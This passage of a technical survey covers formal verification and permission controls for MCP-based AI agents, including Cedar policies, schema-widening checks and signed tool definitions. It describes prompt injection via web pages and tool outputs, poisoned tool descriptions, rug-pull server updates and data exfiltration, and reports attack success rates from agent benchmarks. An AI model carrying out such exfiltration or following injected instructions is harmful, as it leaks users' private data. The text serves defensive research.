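These answers concern the text of the arguments. If the project folder contains a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file, a path inside the folder can open a private key stored elsewhere. Cedar's designers left out operators that transform strings because they would interfere with automated reasoning, and Cedar's *Security requirement* makes the application responsible for normalising its inputs first. The email rule has a similar weakness. Cedar allows the text `eve@attacker.example,bob@example.org` because it ends in the company's domain, and a mail tool that accepts lists of addresses will send Eve a copy. A solver would correctly confirm that every permitted recipient ends in `@example.org`, but that result would not alert the administrator to the leak.

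### Proofs about Cedar itself

The analysis is useful only if Cedar's software follows its own rules. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- A matching prohibition always leads to denial.
- A request without a matching permission always fails.
- Every allowed request has a matching permission.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them change the decision.
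- The shortcut that picks out the relevant policies gives the same decision as the full set.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every evaluation finishes.

Customers run a separate program, written in Rust, with about 15,700 lines of code compared with 1,700 for the Lean model. Its developers haven't proved that the program and the model agree, but they test this each day by comparing their answers on millions of random policies and requests. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various components. Six of those came from tests of the parser, which the Lean model doesn't cover. This approach seems sensible, since proving properties of the Rust code would have been much harder with the tools of 2024, but it means that the evidence about the product comes from the tests, because the seven theorems describe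 Cedar's design.

AWS has since proved the translation into solver formulas correct in both directions. If the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for all requests, and if it reports a violation, a real request causes it. Cedar's published theorems establish this for well-formed inputs. *SymCert* describes verified parts from which developers can build further analyses, including one that turns a solver's answer back into a concrete request. Users still have to trust the solver or check the proofs it produces.

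### Policies written by a model

Even a perfectly verified Cedar will enforce a bad policy. Most organisations have their rules in English, and a language model can translate them into Cedar in seconds, but often with mistakes that are hard to see. In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) therefore specify what the policy should do before any model writes it.

1. The system splits a requirements document into sentences, and a model turns each requirement into a small formal condition. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves or rejects each one.
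2. The system combines the approved conditions into a plan. The plan has floors, which are requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.
3. A model writes the policy. Cedar's solver checks that *L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*, where *P* is the set of requests that the policy allows, *L* the requests in the floors and *U* those within the ceilings.
4. If a check fails, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It cannot change the plan.

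The team compared this with asking the same model, GPT-6-Luna, for a policy directly. They used 200 cases, each with a reference policy withheld from both methods.

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Allows exactly the same requests as the reference | 178 | 132 |
| Finished, but does not match | 19 | 68 |
| Did not finish | 3 | 0 |

All 19 mismatched AutoCedar policies satisfied their plans, and in every case the plan was wrong. This partly follows from logic, because when the requirements list every permitted case, the floors and the ceiling coincide, so only one set of allowed requests can pass verification and any error must come from the plan. More worryingly, in 17 of the 19 cases the floors included requests that the reference denied, so the verified policy granted access that it should have refused.

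The reviewer is therefore the main safeguard, and the team has not yet evaluated AutoCedar with people in that role. In one of its examples, a musician wants her band to be able to download an album. If the reviewer approves a condition that tests only whether a user's role is "band member", members of every band on the site can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake. The solver also checks only the actions that the requirements mention, so a policy that permits an unmentioned tool, such as one that deletes files, can pass every check. This is a serious gap for an agent with dozens of tools, although a ceiling that denied all unmentioned actions would close it.

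The improvement probably comes more from reading the requirements step by step than from the solver. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that, for plans the system builds itself, joining the floors alone would give a policy that passes. Feedback matters more when someone else supplies the plan. On 100 such tasks, a model that saw the plan but had only one attempt succeeded on 84. Ordinary solver feedback raised this to 94, and feedback with an explicit direction raised it to 100.

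AutoCedar's policies for three real sets of requirements (course registration, conference management and health records) correctly decided 268 of the 270 test requests that its schemas could express. Direct generation got 109 of 253 right, and most of its errors were in the health records. These results matter because a model wrote the English in the 200 cases from structured specifications, and that English is more explicit than the English in most real documents.

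### Rules that depend on earlier calls

AutoCedar covers access control in general, while *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) focuses on agents. Its system takes an agent's instructions, its MCP tool definitions and any written policies, and uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro to turn them into Cedar rules. Cedar's own tools check the rules for errors and contradictions, and a second model checks whether they match the English text. Without a reviewed plan to compare against, the check on meaning is only as reliable as that second model.

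The test used a policy of 88 rules and recorded runs of agents that work with electronic patient records. Another team had already coded 23 of the rules by hand. With those hand-coded rules in force, the generated Cedar policy would still have blocked 85 of the 86 runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their policy covers more of the rules. It does cover more, but a policy that denied every change would have blocked all 86 of these ordinary runs. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before it writes. The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the policy. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way, as this policy might well do.

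They also identify a limit of Cedar itself: it has no memory of earlier requests. One of the medical rules requires an allergy check before a medication order, so the software around Cedar has to keep a history and supply it with each request. The same applies to the rule against leaks that Snyk's web page attack broke, which could look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
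when { context.session.web_text && context.session.private_text }
unless { context.session.user_approved };
```

A solver can check this rule, but the host must supply the three facts. To do so, the host needs labels that show which tools return text from strangers and which return private data.

### Skills that declare their capabilities

One way to obtain such facts is to compare a component's declaration with its code. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes this for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each skill has a manifest that lists its capabilities, such as `fs.read` for reading files and `net.egress` for sending data over the network. The property to prove, capability containment, is

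Π(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

where *D* is the declared set, *τ* is the sequence of tool calls and script effects in a session, and Π(*τ*) is the set of capabilities that appear in it.

Metere combines three methods. A static analyser reads each script without running it and calculates the most it could do. A type checker at the boundary between the model and the tools rejects any call that needs an undeclared capability. A solver then searches all sequences of calls up to a fixed length for a violation. With ten capabilities and eight calls, there are 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. The resulting evidence is distributed with the skill, so the agent's software can recheck it at startup without trusting whoever produced it. The proposal treats the language model as an adversary that may output any call. Metere has released code that implements all three methods.

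Capability containment is a weak property, however, because it restricts which kinds of capability a skill uses but not how the skill combines them. A skill that summarises web pages and local documents would correctly declare both `fs.read` and `net.egress`. Snyk's hidden paragraph could then make it read a private file and send it out using only the capabilities it declared. The definition is also too strict in one respect. Read literally, it counts requests that the runtime denies, so a manipulated model breaks containment just by asking for an undeclared capability.

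### Four hints from the server

Skill scripts can be inspected, but the code of a remote MCP server usually cannot, so a client depends on what the server declares. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four behavioural annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
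| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something as well as add | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | true | Examine its output for untrusted text |

The annotations default to the worst case, and clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. A server that departs from the defaults can only make its tool look safer, and a client should not believe that from a server it doesn't trust. If the server keeps the defaults, the client learns nothing new. The annotations therefore help with security only when the client already has a reason to trust the server, for example because the same company runs both.

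Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when developers first proposed the annotations, asking how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The compromise was to call them all hints. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post by MCP's maintainers, reports that many servers omit the annotations and no client lets users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users turn on.

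Annotations on individual tools also provide little information about the risks of combining them. A tool that searches email is harmless until the same session includes one that can send data out. `openWorldHint` could help a client notice this, but it doesn't distinguish bringing in untrusted text from sending private data out. Snyk's fetch tool did both. A proposed `egressHint` would mark only tools that can send data out.

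### Labels on results and checks before a call

Developers propose changes to MCP in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity labels to requests and responses. The email rule above depends on these labels. A mail server could then mark one message as private and another as public, instead of giving the whole tool one description. The GitHub user kapil8811 has submitted code to an experimental repository, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, that lets servers declare several kinds of sensitive data, including health records, financial details and passwords.

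According to the summary in Model Context Protocol (2026), the proposal lets the sensitivity of a session rise but never fall, and the record of where data came from keeps growing. This resembles the single context label in FIDES and would have the same drawback, that one private message would make the rest of the session count as private. It would still be a large improvement for hosts that currently have no labels.

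SEP-1862, also by Morrow, deals with tools whose risk depends on their arguments. An article on DEV Community gives the example of a file tool that can read and delete. The tool's fixed annotations have to describe the worst case, so the client asks for confirmation even when the agent is only reading. Under the proposal, the client would first send the arguments to the server in a `tools/resolve` request and receive annotations for that call. The GitHub discussion of the proposal describes a similar problem with credentials. Ideally, GitHub's server would open public repositories without requesting broad authority, but a single scope for the whole tool cannot distinguish them from private ones.

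The check could itself leak data. If the arguments contain stolen data, a hostile server would receive it in the `tools/resolve` request, before the user has approved anything. Clients would have to apply their rules on outgoing data to both the check and the call.

Neither proposal is part of MCP. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists both as drafts on the agenda of an interest group that Morrow and Reichel lead. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The July 2026 revision of MCP has no `tools/resolve` method, and its annotations on result content cover the intended audience, priority and modification time, but not secrecy or trust.

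The maintainers ask whether each such proposal is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a proposal works only when the annotation is true, they consider it a contract that belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. This distinction is helpful but awkward for SEP-1913, because its sensitivity labels can be either. A label is a hint when it adds a warning to a prompt, but it becomes a contract when it decides whether a `forbid` rule applies, because the solver's proof is irrelevant to what happens if the label is false.

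### Starting from possible harm

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose making labels compulsory. They begin with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that aviation and car designers use to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as intended. The analyst lists the people a system affects, what each of them values and how they could lose it, then asks which system behaviours could cause each loss. The answers become requirements and then formal rules.

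Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. When a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, so a threat model built around attackers would probably miss this disclosure. STPA finds it by starting from the user's privacy. STPA could also supply unwritten requirements, which AutoCedar cannot recover from a document. The team behind the 88-rule medical policy used STPA to expand it.

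The rules fall into four groups.

| Group | Effect | Example for the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Always deny | Private event details in an email to someone who is not attending |
| Mustlist | Require an action | One email to each attendee after every change |
| Allowlist | Permit without asking | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Ask the user | A private detail that the user may want to share |

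Cedar could express all of these except the mustlist, provided the host supplied the facts. A permission check cannot make a model send an email. At most, it could refuse other calls until the agent has sent the notifications.

To enforce the rules, Doshi and colleagues would require every MCP server to state what its tools can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is verified. A value can also be "unsure". The host could then block private data from any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user about data that might be personal. The calendar privacy rule treats every event as private to its attendees, so it is easier to enforce than a rule that relies on a model to recognise sensitive titles.

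The team checked a model of the design in Alloy. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a case where private data leaked into an email. With the rules, it found no violations in sequences up to a fixed length, and harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying the participants, still worked. The design is at an early stage, and the team still planned to build a program that enforces such rules on real agents.

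A required label can still be wrong. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools. For other tools, they suggest limiting agents to approved vendors or demanding certification. They say software might eventually verify some labels against a tool's code, much as Metere proposes for skills. Until then, someone has to examine each server and vouch for its labels, and do so again whenever the server changes its tools.

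## Measurements of how tool authority grows after approval

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` argument, which can be any text and selects the program that interprets the command. The update is backward compatible in that every old call still works, but the user's existing approval now covers more than it did, and a policy written for one interpreter no longer determines what can run.

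*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) compared hundreds of releases of published MCP servers and found many updates that expanded a tool's authority. Some browsers disable an extension when an update adds a permission, until the user agrees to it. MCP tools have no comparable list of permissions, so SchemaCaps compares their input schemas. The client sees the same change whether an honest developer widens a tool to add a feature or a hostile one does so in a rug pull, after users have approved the tool.

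### When an update grants more

An argument carries authority if its value can change what a tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how the action runs. For example, `shell` and a `webhookUrl` that receives results carry authority, but a limit on the number of search results does not. An argument's name doesn't reliably show whether it carries authority, so the client can keep its own list of arguments that it considers harmless. This list is empty by default, so SchemaCaps treats every argument as carrying authority.

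The comparison uses effective values, because an omitted argument can still affect a call. The effective value is the one in the call if there is one, otherwise the default declared in the schema, and otherwise ⊥, which means that the server decides. Let *E*(*S*) be the set of all combinations of effective values that the authority-carrying arguments can take in calls that the schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S*′ is non-amplifying if

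*E*(*S*′) ⊆ *E*(*S*)

or in words: the new schema permits no combination that the old one ruled out. Backward compatibility is an inclusion in the opposite direction, because it requires the new schema to accept every old call.

Here is a simplified version of the old Desktop Commander schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": { "type": "string" },
    "timeout_ms": { "type": "integer" }
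  },
  "required": ["command"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The new version adds `"shell": { "type": "string" }` to the properties. The last line of the schema forbids undeclared fields, so before the update the effective value of `shell` could only be ⊥.

| Argument | Before | After | No new values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `command` | Any string | Any string | Yes |
| `timeout_ms` | ⊥ or any integer | ⊥ or any integer | Yes |
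| `shell` | ⊥ | ⊥ or any string | No |
| Undeclared fields | ⊥ | ⊥ | Yes |

The row for `shell` fails, so the update needs a new approval. If the developer had instead limited `timeout_ms` to 60,000, some old calls would have stopped working, but the agent would have gained no authority and the approval could have remained valid. Making `shell` a required argument would both break old calls and widen the grant.

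The row for undeclared fields guards against a two-step change. A server could first delete the line that forbids undeclared fields, then declare `shell` one release later. The schema would already accept a field called `shell` by then, so a check of the second release alone might find nothing new. SchemaCaps catches the first step because it tracks undeclared fields as a separate argument.

### Why separate checks can fail

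Checking each argument separately is not always enough. For example, a hypothetical tool deletes pages and accepts an `id`, a `full_path` or both. Its old schema uses `anyOf` to require at least one of them, and its new schema drops that requirement.

| Call | Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|
| `id` only | Accepts | Accepts |
| `full_path` only | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both | Accepts | Accepts |
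| Neither | Rejects | Accepts |

Each argument can be any string or ⊥ both before and after the update, so both separate checks pass. But the update newly allows the combination (⊥, ⊥), and a badly written server might respond to it by deleting every page.

Checking each argument separately is safe if the old schema allowed every combination of the individually allowed values, because any new combination must then include a new value. SchemaCaps looks for keywords that can break this condition, such as `anyOf`, `not` and `if`. If one of them links the relevant arguments, SchemaCaps treats the result as unknown and asks the user.

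The full rule also suspends a tool if the server's identity changes or if the server withdraws a reassuring annotation, for example by no longer marking the tool as read-only. The user can then approve the new version, tighten the policy or refuse. If only the tool's description has changed, SchemaCaps keeps the approval without asking the user. The changed description in the WhatsApp attack showed that this omission is serious, so a host that uses SchemaCaps still needs a separate check on descriptions.

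### A short proof and a faulty rule

Ameur and colleagues proved in Coq, a program that checks proofs, that the guarantee holds over a series of updates. If SchemaCaps accepts every step from *S*₀ to *S*ₙ without asking, then

*E*(*S*ₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ *E*(*S*₁) ⊆ *E*(*S*₀)

so many small updates cannot add up to a larger grant. The 117-line proof also covers the condition for separate checks. It assumes that each individual inclusion is correct, and the software that decides those inclusions has no proof.

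That software builds on an existing tool called jsonsubschema. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) reports that the tool handles almost every case found in practice, based on 8,548 pairs of real schemas, and gives no answer for some others. Ameur and colleagues found the more dangerous problem that it sometimes accepts a new schema that allows more than the old one. For example, it can miss an update that lets a true-or-false argument take either value when it was previously fixed at one. In their benchmark, which is small enough to enumerate every possible value, jsonsubschema wrongly accepted 37 of the 314 pairs in which the new schema allowed something extra. Rewriting the true-or-false arguments reduced this to nine, and a random search for counterexamples caught the rest.

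The benchmark also exposed a flaw in the rule. The version that conference reviewers had accepted missed 27 of 330 widening updates. In 24 of them, the server had removed an argument that was required or had a default, so the server now made a choice that the call used to specify. The team fixed the rule, which then missed none of these updates and none of 333 in a second set. An earlier test on real servers had overlooked the same kind of update because its designers had made the same mistake. The new results are encouraging, but they come from the same team and the same test-case generator.

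To extend the guarantee from what a tool's schema accepts to what the tool does, the proof must also assume that the server never does more than the arguments permit. A client cannot check this assumption from the schema.

### Real updates in 39 packages

Ameur and colleagues' pilot covered MCP's official reference servers and, from the large software registry npm, the 15 most downloaded third-party servers that responded to a request for their tools. They installed up to 20 releases of each package, dated January 2025 to September 2026, with the dependencies available on each release date. In total, 604 releases of 39 packages returned a list of tools.

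Between successive releases, the input schemas of existing tools changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of the 580 widened at least one argument or opened the schema to undeclared fields. The 412 mostly reflects how often developers add features, because every argument is treated as carrying authority. Under that assumption, almost any compatible change that affects which calls a schema accepts counts as widening, including adding an argument that limits search results.

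To find changes that expanded a tool's authority, the team used a program that flags suspicious argument names. Two authors then labeled 176 arguments by hand without seeing the program's output, and a third settled their 29 disagreements. The authors confirmed 66 of the 84 compatible changes the program had flagged and found ten more it had missed. At least 76 updates therefore added or widened an argument that carries authority while keeping every old call valid. Besides `shell`, examples include `webhookUrl` in the web-scraping server Firecrawl and `target_project_id` in GitLab's server.

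These updates were concentrated in a few packages. All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two packages accounted for 62 of them. One of the two, a server for automating mobile devices, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The official servers had no flagged changes. When the team resampled the packages at random, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The pilot shows that such updates happen in popular software, but it can't give a rate for MCP as a whole. It also left out servers that run only over the web.

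### How often users would have to approve again

Because of approval fatigue, a rule should also require approval as rarely as possible. The table shows the results of applying six rules to the same releases. It leaves out 907 entirely new tools, which need approval under every rule.

| When the rule requires a new approval | Approvals | What it can miss in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Nothing |
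| The input schema changes | 1,197 | Changed descriptions |
| The new schema may accept a call that the old one rejected | 693 | Changed descriptions, defaults and some removed arguments |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument carrying authority | 645 | Changed descriptions |
| Old calls may stop working | 617 | The 412 compatible widenings |
| SchemaCaps, with authority judged by argument names | 413 | Changed descriptions and misleading names |

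SchemaCaps requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility rule, but mostly for different updates. It accepts 394 of the 617 updates that the compatibility rule would send to the user, because they give the agent no new authority. Both rules require approval for the other 223.

SchemaCaps reduces approvals by a smaller share when a host also checks descriptions. Another 807 updates changed only a tool's description or title, so combining the two checks would require at least about 1,450 approvals. That is fewer than the 2,004 needed to approve every change to a schema, description or title, but more than the 1,197 needed to approve every schema change alone. Nobody has tested how many of these prompts users would consider necessary. Marking obviously harmless arguments in advance would reduce the number of prompts, but automating this is risky. In the results for argument names, a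 quarter of the arguments that the program flagged did not carry authority, and it missed at least 40% of those that did.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On the team's test machine, a prototype that sits between client and server added about half a millisecond to each call. Judging a changed tool, which happens once per change, took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 10.5 seconds.

### Eight clients and scanners

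At the end of September 2026, Ameur and colleagues checked how existing products respond when an approved tool's schema widens. They built a server that removed a restriction on paths from its file-reading tool and added a `webhookUrl` during a session, but kept the tool's name and description the same.

| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript and Python SDKs | Tests and source code | Send the wider call without comparing schemas |
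| Vercel AI SDK | Tests and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports any change |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Tests and source code | Compared only descriptions, a check that later versions dropped |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval because the tool's name is the same |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Updates the list of tools; permission rules match names |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |

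None of the six products whose behaviour the team could determine requests a new approval. The three SDKs are weak evidence of a failure because they are libraries, and the host normally decides when to ask the user. VS Code is stronger evidence because it is a host and its approvals remain in force after the change. The optional check in Vercel's SDK suggests that detecting a change is easy and that choosing which changes warrant the user's attention is the harder design problem.

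### More expressive schemas

MCP's July 2026 revision lets input schemas use every keyword of the current JSON Schema standard. The specification had formally limited these schemas to a type, a list of properties and a list of required fields, according to *SEP-2106* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026). The proposal's security section covers schemas that load remote content or take too long to process, but not how to compare one version of a schema with the next.

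The change should make such comparisons harder, though this is an inference that nobody has yet measured. The newly permitted keywords include those that SchemaCaps cannot decide on and refers to the user. In its benchmark, 135 of 600 updates started from a schema that related arguments to each other, and all 135 would have been left to the user. The pilot had only 20 undecided cases, but most of its releases came out before July. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (2026) notes that jsonsubschema supports only an older version of the standard, without recursion or general negation. Even for that version the problem is EXPTIME-hard, so the worst cases take exponential time.

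However, more expressive schemas can reveal more about a tool's authority, although comparing them takes more work. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that developers often had to put complex conditions in a tool's description or in the server's code. If a condition such as "transfers above this amount need a second approver" moves into the schema, a client can see when a later release removes it.

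For now, practical problems limit their use. Hungerford's *Measuring tool input schema fidelity* reports that Anthropic's interface and an older OpenAI one reject schemas with `oneOf` at the top level, and that neither the TypeScript nor the Python SDK for MCP checks arguments faithfully against the full standard unless the developer adds another validator. The reasoning behind SchemaCaps assumes that calls outside the approved schema never go through. SchemaCaps checks calls itself, but other clients might copy its comparison and rely on the SDK to check calls.

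### Larger surveys of published servers

Much larger studies confirm that servers change quickly, though they contain less information about authority. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or connection destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had only rewritten a description, so 40.6% is not the share that gained authority. More seriously, 370 servers had moved their web address to a different host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover.

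Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, but only 3.3% changed their description. As in the pilot by Ameur and colleagues, changes were concentrated in a few servers. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters of the servers never changed. Bharti found that rechecking only the busiest servers would miss most changed descriptions, partly because about half of them came from servers too new to have a history.

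Neither study could measure changes to tools, because the registry does not store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did compare tools and found that later versions modified 32.5% of the original ones and dropped another 22.1%. The average numbers of tools and parameters both rose. These increases are consistent with growing authority but do not establish it, since many new parameters are harmless.

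Estimates of excessive permissions depend heavily on the method. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers for signs of overly broad authority, such as wildcard scopes, and flagged 127. A manual check of 42 of these findings confirmed ten, which lowers the estimate from 0.88% of servers to 0.21%, or about 30. Servers that forward a caller's credential to another service were more common, at about 0.54% after the same correction. About 6.8% of servers were open to the network without authentication.

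*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) looked instead at whether servers check authorisation on every call. It classed more than half of the tools in its developer category as insecure because they either never checked authorisation or failed to check it properly on each call. Kraishan's 0.21% is far lower mainly because the two studies measured different things. A server can request narrow scopes and still reuse one caller's authorisation for the next, so Kraishan's figure is weak evidence of how safely servers use the authority they have.

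### New behaviour behind the same schema

Comparing schemas cannot detect a change made only to a server's code. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) found two releases of MCP's reference Git server in which the same call had different security effects, although the relevant tool definition had not changed.

It also shows how a safer default can create a risk. When a request to create a repository doesn't specify its visibility, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. If an agent prepares such a request for the new version and the network delivers it to a machine still running the old one, the repository will be public. In this case the definition changed, so a comparison could reveal the new default, but only if the client fetched the definition again before sending the call.

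One way to detect changed behaviour is to test the tool. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, record a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then later send a secret selection of the same inputs and compare the results. If the tool's behaviour differs on a share *φ* of possible inputs, *m* random tests find a difference with probability

1 − (1 − *φ*)^*m*

If a tool's behavior differs on 1% of inputs, 32 tests detect the difference about 28% of the time, and 512 tests detect it more than 99% of the time. A hostile server can make *φ* nearly zero by misbehaving only for one customer or one file name. It can also return the correct answer while secretly sending a copy elsewhere, and these tests never detect that. Because testing a tool means running it, the method suits read-only tools and test environments better than a tool that makes payments.

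The team repeated its tests on 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began giving different responses even though the installed version had not changed. Three returned weather data that had legitimately been updated, and three changed after a reinstallation brought in a newer version of another library. The seventh, a recommender for AWS documentation, gradually drifted until all its responses differed. None of this was evidence of malice, but it shows that a server's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned.

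In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced tools on four servers with altered copies and had an agent perform 16 tasks. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the tests and in nine with them. The remaining errors came from two tools, because no test input triggered their altered behaviour. The benchmark recorded every task as successful, with or without the altered tools, so monitoring task completion alone would not have revealed the changes.

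### Signed tool definitions

Digital signatures solve part of the problem. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that works as follows:

1. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions.
2. The client verifies the signature with the provider's public key before showing the tool to the user or the model.
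3. After approval, the client stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
4. A new version requires a new approval. If the definition changes but the version number does not, the client warns of tampering and also asks again.

A signature prevents an impostor from publishing a convincing copy of another company's tool, provided the client knows the real company's key. It would also catch a changed description, as would the hash comparison that Acharya and Gupta propose, but it cannot show that the provider is honest.

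Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider secretly adds code that searches the user's documents and uploads financial files, while keeping the old version number. They suggest including a hash of the server's technical interface in the signed definition, so that a change to the interface requires a new version. But here the interface can stay the same, so the provider would sign nothing new and every check would pass. ETDI therefore protects well against impersonation and altered definitions, but offers little protection against a provider that changes its own code.

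ETDI would also ask for approval often. Every change to a definition needs a new version, so the packages in the SchemaCaps pilot would have required at least the 2,004 approvals in the table above. The two designs could be combined, with ETDI verifying who published an update and SchemaCaps deciding which schema changes need the user's attention. The client would still have to treat new descriptions as suspect.

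Some software already uses hashes to detect changes to a tool after approval. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes a hash of each tool's description and schema for this purpose. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes SEP-1766, a proposal to require every MCP server to publish such a hash for each tool. The proposal was still open in May, and the list of changes in the July revision includes neither hashes nor signatures for tool definitions. Under its charter, the work of the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group includes deciding whether to treat a change after approval as a matter of versioning, a reason to ask the user again or a security event.

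## Attack experiments on permission controls

A schema comparison shows which calls an updated tool would accept, but not whether an attacker can get an agent to make them. To find out, researchers give a working agent a simulated mailbox or bank account, plant an attack and record what happens. These experiments include the model's behaviour, which most proofs leave out, but they cover only the attacks someone thought to try.

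### Tasks, planted attacks and two scores

Later experiments follow the design of AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. The attacker's text is in data that a tool returns during the task. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 629 pairs: 144 in banking, 105 in workplace chat, 140 in travel and 240 in office work. *NOMOS* (2026) uses a version with 560 office pairs, which brings the total to 949, the same number of attacks used to test CaMeL with several agents.

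After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated accounts and computes two scores:

attack success rate = attacks that reached their goal / attacks tried

task completion = user tasks completed / user tasks tried

A permission control is useful only if it blocks attacks and still lets the agent complete its tasks. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL with the model gpt-5.6-luna on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent also completed none of its tasks.

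The attack score can be too high or too low. *NOMOS* tests a gate that checks tool calls against rules compiled from a written policy. With a Llama model behind the gate, AgentDojo scored 10.5% of the chat attacks as successful, although none of them had run a malicious call that changed anything. Some of AgentDojo's attack goals need only a sentence in the agent's reply, which a gate on tool calls cannot stop. The score also did not count payments that attackers had diverted to people the user already paid, or nine office runs in which the agent deleted something on the attacker's orders.

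Recent models also resist many of the older attacks on their own. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports 20 banking tests on each of two current models, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. Adding a strict list of permitted payees therefore had no measurable security benefit on these tests. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so its test of the permission check does not depend on how well the model resists persuasion.

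### Benchmarks built for MCP

AgentDojo's tools are ordinary functions, so it cannot test attacks on servers or connections. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, cover 17 types of attack on four parts of an MCP system. They tried each type 15 times on each of three products. The February 2026 version of their paper gives these average attack success rates:

| Part attacked | Example | Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5 | OpenAI with GPT-4.1 | Cursor 2.3 |
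|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Prompt injection | 33.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Protocol | Tampering with traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Server | Poisoned tool description | 78.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Host | Altered configuration | 58.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Direct prompt injection never succeeded on Claude Desktop and always succeeded on Cursor, while poisoned tool descriptions worked every time on all three products tested. Two add-on defences stopped only 17.9% and 28.9% of attacks on average. All three products now have newer models, so the results that depend on a model's judgement are out of date. The protocol attacks depend on the connection, and repeating one 15 times in the same laboratory adds little evidence beyond the first success.

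Some of the benchmark's 0% attack success rates are misleading. When Yang and colleagues planted instructions in a tool's output, none of the attacks on the OpenAI product succeeded, but the product didn't refuse any of them either. Under the benchmark's definitions, all 15 attempts must have failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file. A reader who saw only the attack success rate would probably think the model had resisted them.

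MCP Security Bench, from October 2025, groups 12 attack types by when they act: while the model is planning, calling a tool or reading the response, or at several of these stages. Li and colleagues ran it on three recent models without a defence. Attacks during the tool call succeeded 38.8% of the time on Qwen-3.8-27B, 98.8% on gpt-5.6-luna and 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qwen completed only 46% of its tasks under attack, compared with about 90% for the other two, so it probably looks safer partly because it is worse at using tools.

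The benchmark combines its two scores into one:

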